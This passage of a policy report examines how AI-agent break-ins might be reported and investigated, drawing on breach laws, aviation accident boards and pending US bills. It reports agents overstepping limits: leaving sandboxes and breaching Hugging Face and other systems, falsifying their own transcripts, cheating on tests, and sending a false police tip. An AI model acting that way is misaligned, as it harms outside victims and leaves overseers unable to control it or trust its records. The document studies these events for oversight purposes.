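OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, in a sense. Mondaq recounts that they moved through OpenAI's internal research systems before reaching Hugging Face. A rule like CIRCIA's could have required OpenAI to report that intrusion by 23 July, three days after it understood what had happened. OpenAI could have claimed the statute's exclusion for attacks carried out in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, since it had asked for the test, but the exclusion is a poor fit because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, not its own network. A more serious problem is that the statute was written for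 victims, so it requires a report to describe the effect on the reporting organisation's own operations. OpenAI could have described the damage to its own network in detail and mentioned Hugging Face only briefly.

NIS2 comes closest to covering the source of an attack, because an incident can count as significant if it causes considerable damage to others. But the incident must still compromise the reporting organisation's own systems or services, and AI development is not one of the directive's listed sectors. An AI company would be covered only through another business, such as cloud computing.

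The SEC's rule has a similar limit. Its definition of an incident includes events "conducted through" a company's systems, but only if they endanger that company's own systems or information. A listed company whose agent harmed only outsiders would have no incident to disclose under this rule. Even if it had one, it would have to disclose it only if it was material to investors, and the same incident is less likely to be material to a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, is listed, and the breaches of three companies that Gemini reportedly carried out in May were probably too small to matter to its investors.

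### Do companies report?

Under-reporting is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the breaches that companies kept secret. The FBI came close to having one in 2022, when its agents secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims, and could see whom it had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of those victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Many had no legal duty to report, so the figure mostly measures voluntary reporting rather than compliance with the law. The comparison is still useful because an AI developer searching its old runs has the same kind of victim list that the gang had.

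Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne's 2018 study of American listed companies compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent after the disclosed attacks, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld one came to light. Part of that gap may be due to investors punishing secrecy, but Amir, Levi and Livne's explanation is that managers tend to withhold the more damaging attacks. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that one had happened.

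Strong penalties did not prevent the best-known case of concealment. In 2016 hackers stole the details of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, although state laws required it to tell the drivers whose licence numbers had leaked. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

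CIRCIA is gentler, with no fine for a late report. Under the provisions on GovInfo, CISA first asks a company for information if it suspects an unreported incident. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it may issue a subpoena, and a court may punish defiance as contempt. With a narrow exception, regulators may not use a report filed with CISA to regulate the company that filed it. If CISA has to subpoena the information, however, it may pass it on for enforcement or prosecution, so a company is usually better off reporting. The protection covers only the company that files the report, so it would not shield OpenAI from what Hugging Face wrote about it.

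European regulators, by contrast, get too many reports. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of the GDPR, up from about 3,300 the year before. Of the roughly 12,000 it had closed by May 2019, more than 82 per cent required no action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5 per cent led to a fine or a formal improvement plan. Officials said at the time that some companies were reporting everything to be safe. This is rational when the deadline is short and missing it can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover. Thomas Helbing notes that this fine can come on top of a penalty for the poor security itself.

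The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 247 breach notifications a day across Europe in the GDPR's first eight months, and 443 a day, or about 162,000 a year, in the year to January 2026. The rate depends heavily on local reporting habits. Dutch organisations report several times as many breaches per head of population as German ones, and their security is unlikely to be that much worse. American companies also expect a large volume of reports under CIRCIA. According to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026), commenters warned that CISA's broad definition of an incident would overwhelm it with reports of little importance.

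A rule for attacks by AI agents would start with far fewer incidents. Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 in about 15 months, and European data protection regulators receive that many reports in a little over three hours. Even if the true number is several times higher, a small office could read every report. It could not if the rule covered every unwanted login by every company's agent, so the comparison is a stronger argument for requiring reports of break-ins than for requiring reports of all agent misbehaviour.

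The short deadline in the SEC's rule has given investors prompt notice of attacks but very little information about them. Companies hurried to comply when the rule took effect in December 2023. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both filed in January 2024 about intrusions by Russian state hackers without having found any material effect. In May the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they had not judged material, so that investors could tell which incidents were serious. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the rule's first year and found that 78 per cent of disclosures came within eight days of discovery but fewer than 10 per cent described the material impact.

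### Does reporting reduce harm?

The standard study of breach laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. Because American states adopted their laws in different years, the researchers could compare how consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission changed from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not. After accounting for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

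A breach law can reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can watch their accounts or cancel a card, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send one. The study could not separate the two effects. Its estimate probably understates the benefit, because people who receive a notice are more likely to discover a theft and complain about it. The estimate is still fragile, because an earlier version of the study, from 2008, had fewer years of data and found no statistically significant effect.

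Later work is less encouraging. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, using American data from 2005 to 2017, found that the laws reduced identity theft only slightly. They saw a clearer benefit where attorneys general published the notices, because security specialists could then learn from them. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler compared states before and after adoption, much as the 2011 study did, but looked at the breaches themselves. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor publicity might explain this.

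Together, the studies give weak support to the idea that mandatory disclosure makes companies more careful. The evidence that notice helps victims protect themselves is somewhat better, though the effect is small. None of the studies measures anything close to an attack by an AI agent. The victim of such an attack is usually an organisation, and a single warning can let it fully fix the problem by replacing a password or closing a security gap, whereas a consumer cannot change a social security number so easily. This is a reason to expect more benefit per notice, but nobody has tested it.

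### What could carry over

Staged reporting is the feature most worth copying. If OpenAI had owed Services Australia reports on NIS2's schedule, it would have had to send a few lines about the Medicare break-in by 13 August, a first assessment two days later and an explanation of the cause within about a month. It would still have had time to prepare the detailed account it wanted to give.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also suits attacks by AI agents, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Data protection law limits this incentive by separately requiring adequate security, and a rule on agents would need a similar duty to monitor the agents.

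The record-keeping rules would transfer easily. CIRCIA requires companies to preserve data relevant to an incident, and CISA proposed in 2024 that they keep it for two years, far longer than the 90 days for which organisations typically keep access logs. Developers could also log agent incidents they judged too minor to report, much like the GDPR's register of unreported breaches.

A personal data trigger would not suit attacks by AI agents. A rule that covered only leaks of personal data would probably have missed the Medicare, German wiki and AI Security Institute cases. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack only if the internal datasets contained personal data, and whether they did has little to do with why the attack alarmed people.

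## What can aviation and other accident investigators teach?

Aviation rules require the evidence to be handed over, whereas data breach rules require only a notice. After an airliner crash, government investigators take the flight recorders, read them and decide what to publish. When METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the terms of access and publication. Aviation also has a separate voluntary system, in which pilots and other workers report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. People who cite aviation as a model for AI agents tend to blend these two very different systems.

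### Who holds the flight recorder

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew say. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating a crash. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it must not assign blame. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, and its investigators must have unrestricted access to the recorders. The countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer may each send a representative with a right to see the evidence. The investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and should finish within a year if they can.

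Under rules like these, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare break-in, with an American representative working alongside its investigators. The investigators would have held OpenAI's trace, but in fact OpenAI decided what to send and when.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody. The airline still owns the recorder and gets it back afterwards. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to lend experts, but it keeps out lawyers and insurers.

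Pilots feared that employers and regulators would use voice recordings against them, so American law limits the release and use of the recordings. The NTSB may not release the audio, and it publishes only the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. People who sue the airline cannot normally obtain the rest, although a judge may allow it after a private review if the published parts are not enough for a fair trial. They also cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, may not use a voice recording to fine an airline or suspend a pilot.

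A trace contains both kinds of record. Tool calls resemble flight-data measurements, while a customer's instructions may be as private as cockpit conversation. Under aviation's compromise, investigators get everything and the public gets the relevant excerpts. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood looked similar, except that OpenAI controlled both the selection and the excerpts.

Annex 13 lets a country release a recording despite these protections when the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The protections also weaken when somebody crashes an aircraft on purpose. If the US attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over the investigation from the NTSB. A similar handover would suit attacks by AI agents, because nobody may know at first whether a person ordered one. Hugging Face suspected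 an outside attacker on 16 July. An investigating body could have started work that day and passed the case to the police only if the evidence pointed to a criminal.

The power to question the company often matters more than the recorder. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the blowout. The NTSB still found the cause, because it could examine the aircraft and Boeing's factory records and question Boeing's staff. Workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. No recorder on the aircraft could have captured this factory work, just as the July traces could not show how OpenAI had trained its model.

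Investigators also cannot make anyone act on their findings. In November 2018, a month after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the country's investigators reported that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The model stayed in service until a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The FAA set up a scheme to collect accounts of such near-misses, but pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it.

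The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA a written account, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees it. The FAA may not use the report in enforcement. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence as long as:

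- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit to hold a licence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Accidents and crimes get no protection at all. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

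NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than two million reports by 2023, about 42,000 a year, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). It publishes hazard warnings and has uncovered information that no other source had. But NASA cannot check most reports, and because reporting is voluntary, the totals do not show how common a problem is.

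ASRS mainly protects individuals. Its nearest equivalent in the July case would have been a confidential channel for OpenAI's on-call staff, who decided on 27 June that they didn't need to stop a run in which agents were misusing an internal server. A report of this near-miss might have warned other laboratories. The system would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have counted as an accident.

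### Nine industries compared

In a paper finished at the research organisation RAND, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The last two columns below show those choices for aviation's two systems.

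| Choice | Options | Accident reports to the NTSB | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Aircraft operators, to investigators | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, exposure to it, near-miss or harm | Harm, and listed serious incidents | Hazards and near-misses |
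| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Investigation and public report | Warnings and a public database |

The choice of goal constrains the other choices most. Wei and Heim found few systems designed both to teach and to punish, because a company that expects a fine for what it reports will report less. Agencies without regulatory power tend to earn more trust. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own oversight look poor. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for separate goals.

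Reporting to an agency that can punish can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. Most research on breach laws has found less benefit. Kesari's result suggests that fear of enforcement can improve security even if it makes companies less candid in their reports.

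Mandatory reporting in the nine industries usually covers only serious harm, such as deaths, and it works poorly when the threshold is vague. American car makers exploited unclear rules about safety defects by denying that the defects existed or affected safety. One maker later recalled vehicles for problems it had disputed. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap. Companies could make the same kind of argument about the catastrophic risk test in the state AI laws. Wei and Heim do not settle on a definition of an AI incident, but for severe cases they favour a short early report that the company can add to later.

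Near-misses need a different approach because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near-misses for every harmful event. The industries mostly collect near-miss reports through voluntary systems, and researchers agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near-misses.

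ASRS has been hard to copy. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined it by 2022, and some withdrew because they thought it did little good. According to the paper, AI companies would probably be no keener. They compete closely and guard technical details, and most of their staff lack the unions that help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

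The paper leaves out incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system, and it does not weigh the burden of reporting against its benefits. An uninstructed attack also does not fit neatly into its categories, because it is a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the victim. The developer and the victim hold different evidence, so a system that collects reports from only one of them will miss much of it. Even for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where most reports come through one central system, air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the FAA's records and add detail to another 7 per cent.

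### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an accident board for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, in 2021, and it started work inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in February 2022.

The board published three reports, covering a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software; Lapsus$, a gang of mostly young hackers; and a Chinese group's theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud. The Microsoft report of April 2024 is the best evidence of what such a board can achieve. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's whole approach to security. Microsoft had also published a theory about how the hackers obtained a key to its systems. It later realised that it had no evidence for the theory, but did not correct the statement for about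 six months, until the board had asked about it repeatedly. An outside reader of OpenAI's report on the July breach might ask equally useful questions about the company's claim that agents did not tamper with its monitoring logs.

The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate, as Microsoft did. Its members were part-time, and many worked for technology companies. It also depended on the government to choose its cases. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had broken into the networks of several federal departments, but it reviewed Log4j instead.

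DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law and given it a limited power of subpoena. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, argued that the board needed the right tools and structure to grow. In 2024 Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed a law for the board "so that no future presidential administration could abolish it", as The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* reported. Congress did not pass such a law. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and it never published its findings.

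### Two bills for a new board

Torres now co-sponsors the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 18 November 2026. The act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would look for the root causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. These incidents would include attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov. A majority of members would have to vote for each investigation, using published criteria.

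Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a rival bill in September, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The table compares both bills with the two existing models.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Statute | Executive order | Proposed statute | Proposed statute |
| Home | Independent agency | DHS | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | CISA, part of DHS |
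| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Part-time officials and industry experts | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes | None mentioned in published summaries |
| Assigns liability | No | No | No | No |

Markey's bill follows the NTSB closely, down to the limit of three members from one party. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the bill covers agents' attacks on federal information systems and critical infrastructure, as well as near-misses. That could exclude the July breach unless Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure. The bill would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, so it borrows both accident investigation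 and voluntary reporting from aviation.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would fix the old board's weakest point, since DHS could not abolish a statutory body by letter. Access to evidence is a more serious problem. The bill has rules on access to information, but a board that could only request traces would depend on the developer's goodwill, as METR and Redwood did in August. A company with something to hide could refuse.

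The board's place inside CISA also raises a question about its independence. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because investigators might have to criticise the department. CISA will receive incident reports under CIRCIA and helps to protect federal networks, so a board investigating an attack on those networks might have to examine CISA's own work.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon in its present form, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the prospects for Markey's version, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a veto override.

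### Is the harness a flight recorder?

In *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Axios quotes Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that the harness "is the flight recorder". He was explaining SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing reports of agent incidents, which he said followed the model of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But ASRS collects written accounts from people. Flight recorders are read by accident investigators, who can do this because the law gives them custody.

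The comparison is also weak because regulators require airlines to carry recorders and specify what they must survive, while nobody requires the furniture wholesaler in the earlier example to keep a log. The harness may record everything or nothing, and the wholesaler can delete the file at any time. The harness is also less separate from the agent it records than a voice recorder is from the pilots. Pilots can switch off a voice recorder, but they cannot easily make it store words they never spoke, whereas some of the July agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

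In aviation, the airline owns the flight recorder, but investigators are entitled to hold it for as long as they need it. With an agent, the wholesaler may hold the tool calls while the developer keeps the full reasoning trace. Who may see each depends on contracts, which a supplier with a grievance has not signed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would adopt part of the aviation rule by requiring companies to preserve forensic records after certain incidents, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

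No rule specifies what an agent's log must contain, either. American regulations list 88 measurements that a modern airliner's data recorder must store. The layout of the data varies between aircraft, so airlines must keep the documents needed to decode it. OpenTelemetry, an open project for software monitoring, has been developing common names for the steps in an agent's run, but companies don't have to use them. An official list of required fields would probably help investigators more than a single file format, because software can convert between formats but can't recover a field that nobody recorded.

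There are currently few enough recorded agent incidents for a board to examine the serious ones individually, as aviation investigators do. Manifold Security's ledger averages about 47 a year, while the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024. If near-misses were 300 times as common as agent incidents, there would be about 14,000 a year, a third of what the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles on average.

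Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 43 per million, while ICAO's figure equals about 2.6 accidents per million departures. Those runs were hacking exercises, so ordinary use should be much safer. But agents could run far more often than airliners fly. At one break-in per million runs, a billion runs a year would produce 1,000 break-ins, more than ten times the number of airline accidents, and no board could give each of them a year-long investigation.

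## Which events should be reported, by whom and how fast?

An accident board can investigate only the events it hears about. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, but outsiders would probably never have heard of most of the 2026 break-ins if the companies had kept quiet. A reporting rule for AI agents therefore has to describe events that a company will recognise, and specify which company must report and when the deadline starts.

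### Harm, crossed boundaries and near-misses

The simplest trigger for a report is harm above a threshold, such as a death or a billion dollars of damage. People with different views on AI policy can usually agree on whether someone died. Officials can check the harm without reading a trace, and they receive few reports. Companies don't risk a fine for missing a subtle sign in their logs.

Arnold and Llerena object that a law that covers only massive harm gives the government little information it would not get anyway. The amount of harm also depends on luck. In the worst of the three incidents Anthropic found in its tests, the models reached several hundred rows of one company's data. Similar conduct against a hospital might have done far more damage, yet other developers could have learned much the same from either incident.

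A second kind of trigger is a crossed boundary, such as an agent entering a system or leaving a test environment without permission, whether or not harm follows. This trigger suits the evidence companies have. The furniture wholesaler whose agent used a supplier's password can see in its own trace that the agent signed in, but it cannot tell whether the supplier lost any business as a result, and may never find out.

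A reporting rule would produce far fewer reports if it covered only boundaries that belong to somebody else. Under that rule, Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs would have produced three reports, and the AI Security Institute's July tests would have produced one. If every attempt to cross a boundary were reportable, the important cases would be hard to find among the reports. The usual objection to mandatory reporting is that agents cross boundaries all the time. Arnold and Llerena quote a METR report, published before the Hugging Face breach, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests.

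The third kind of event is a near-miss. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. No safeguard from the institute or the model's developer stopped the code, so the next attempt might succeed. A rule that required reporting only after harm would miss this warning, and a rule that required a successful break-in might miss it too.

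But calling an event a near-miss means judging what would have happened otherwise, and there are many more near-misses than incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, warned in May against treating incident reporting, information sharing and incident response as the same thing, because the result may be "too broad to be actionable". Its members have an interest in a narrow rule because they would have to file the reports, but the point is sound. It also fits Wei and Heim's finding that other industries mostly collect near-misses through voluntary schemes.

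### The federal definitions

In October the US government adopted definitions based on boundaries and near-misses, but only as guidance. The definitions refer to AI as SI, short for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have used in official documents since an executive order this year. The term does not imply that a system outperforms people.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. An "SI control near-miss" is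 an occurrence that did not result in an SI control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent ...".

The word "implicit" makes the first definition much broader. Nobody told the wholesaler's agent to stay out of the supplier's order system, but a request for the price of oak boards implies that limit. An incident can count even if it affects no outsider and involves no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outside parties, so the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police would qualify.

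The guidance does not define "significant". For now, the agencies expect each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. A company could therefore follow the guidance and still decide that an embarrassing event was not significant.

Excluding adversaries causes a different problem. Under one footnote, an agent counts as instructed if it followed text that an attacker planted, or if someone deliberately built a hidden weakness into the model. This makes sense in a document about whether agents stay within their mandate. A second footnote separates control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target, but one event can be both.

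If the exclusion determined which incidents must be reported, however, a company would have to know an incident's cause before it knew whether to report it. Suppose the supplier's website had contained hidden text telling visiting agents to use the password. The supplier would have suffered the same intrusion, but the wholesaler would have had no SI control incident to report, and would have had to read everything the agent saw that morning to find this out. The decision to file a first report should not depend on this distinction, which belongs in a later report on the cause.

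### What the proposals would require

Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a federal reporting duty. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) three weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

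Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry scheme, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

| | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Clock | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
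| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade control or gain unauthorised access; stolen weights; dangerous capabilities; near-misses | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Commerce Department, which informs Congress | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Up to $2 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; deception of the developer | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours to police if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
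| SAFE draft | Unauthorised access to an outside system; breach of confidential information; continued probing of a live target; some near-misses | Any member, whatever its role | Affected organisations, then the exchange, then the public | As soon as possible; 4 business days; 30 days; 90 days for the remedy | None reported |
| Federal guidance | SI control incidents and near-misses | Organisations that train or evaluate agents; possibly those that deploy them | Affected parties, then government, then the public | Existing legal deadlines, then voluntary sharing | None |
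| Arnold and Llerena | Events that change what officials or the public understand about the risks | Developers, including for unreleased models | Government, which passes on what others need | Brief notice, then a full report; slower for less urgent events | Not specified; they want investigative powers |

Moran's bill lists seven categories, three of which concern what a model can do. A developer might have to file a report because its new model did well on a hacking test, even if no incident had occurred. Officials may find that information useful, but it is closer to product notification than to incident reporting, and collecting both would mix very different documents.

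The near-miss category in Moran's bill is better than the federal definition. It covers events that were reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk, but were "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a third party's conduct or luck. A company whose controls prevented the event would have no near-miss to report under the bill, but it might under the federal definition, which can cover an agent that came foreseeably close to an incident before a control stopped it. The bill's version leaves fewer events to report and gives companies a reason to build good controls.

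The FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories in the state laws but removes the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that three of the four categories now require no harm. It also notes that an earlier proposal, GAAIA, allowed 15 days for reporting instead of 72 hours. Members of the public could also file reports under the FRONTIER Act, so Hugging Face could have used the same channel as OpenAI. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public.

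Neither bill's reporting provisions require anyone to warn the victim. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing and otherwise within 30 days. It could use the report to prevent harm, but would not have to notify the company whose server an agent had entered. The voluntary texts go further. SAFE members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers within 72 hours about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the federal guidance also covers organisations an agent passed through on the way to its target. OpenAI's agents entered accounts on four other services during the July attack.

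None of these texts is close to becoming a binding rule. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records no amendment or vote. The FRONTIER Act has moved a little further. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add provisions on containing agents. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

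Trahan is now rewriting it. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, her version would expand incident reporting and override only those state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Both bills will lapse in January, so the rewrite probably matters more than the July text. Moran will still have some influence as a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to help assess the causes of AI incidents.

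The SAFE draft opened for comment on 4 August, and no final version seems to have followed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, without specifying a number of days.

### Four cases under six rules

The table shows how each rule would have applied if it had been in force and covered the companies involved. These are readings of the texts that no court or agency has tested. The first row uses California's SB 53, which has the same definition as the New York and Illinois laws. The espionage case is the 2025 campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's coding agent.

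| Rule | Hugging Face breach | AI Security Institute's tests | German wiki | GTG-1002 espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Federal "SI control incident" | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes, by the developers | Probably | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| SAFE draft | Yes | Probably, at least as a near-miss | Doubtful | Yes |
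| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules differ most clearly on the espionage campaign. People directed the agent, so it was not an SI control incident, and Anthropic did not lose control of its model in the sense that the FRONTIER Act seems to intend. The SAFE draft would cover the campaign, because its trigger is an AI system entering somebody else's system without authorisation. Axios quotes the draft as providing that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". That sentence was probably written for companies that cause an intrusion by mistake, since the draft goes on to discuss operators who believed that a target was simulated. The rule is also useful for deliberate misuse, because a victim needs the same warning in either case.

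Moran's bill would probably cover the campaign under its category for dangerous cyber capabilities. Its category for model behaviour also lists attempts to gain unauthorised access, but alongside items such as evading oversight and resisting shutdown, so a court might conclude that that category covers only models that act against their operators.

The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that it does not define "loss of control." OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and attacked a third party for days without the company noticing, which most people would call a loss of control. The AI Security Institute, however, had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing a problem. A developer could argue that a model is under control if its operator can switch it off at will. Containment provisions of the kind Subramanyam wants might settle the question.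 Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient grounds for a report, but would not require either.

Their own test catches all four cases but is the hardest to apply, because a company would have to predict which events would change other people's understanding, and an honest compliance officer could get this wrong. They would leave the details to an agency that can write and revise the rules, partly because some kinds of event will become familiar and no longer need reporting. They also suggest narrow categories for the more burdensome disclosures and wider ones where a report takes little effort.

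That arrangement looks better than choosing one trigger for everything. An agent's unauthorised access to an outsider's system is a good trigger for a short, fast report, whoever instructed the agent and whatever damage it did. It would cover Hugging Face, Medicare, Anthropic's tests and the espionage campaign. The same rule could cover attempts that failed only by luck. Companies could report misbehaviour within their own systems in periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena favour for less urgent matters. Unless the rule also covered tampering with a public site, the wiki would remain a borderline case, because anyone may edit a wiki.

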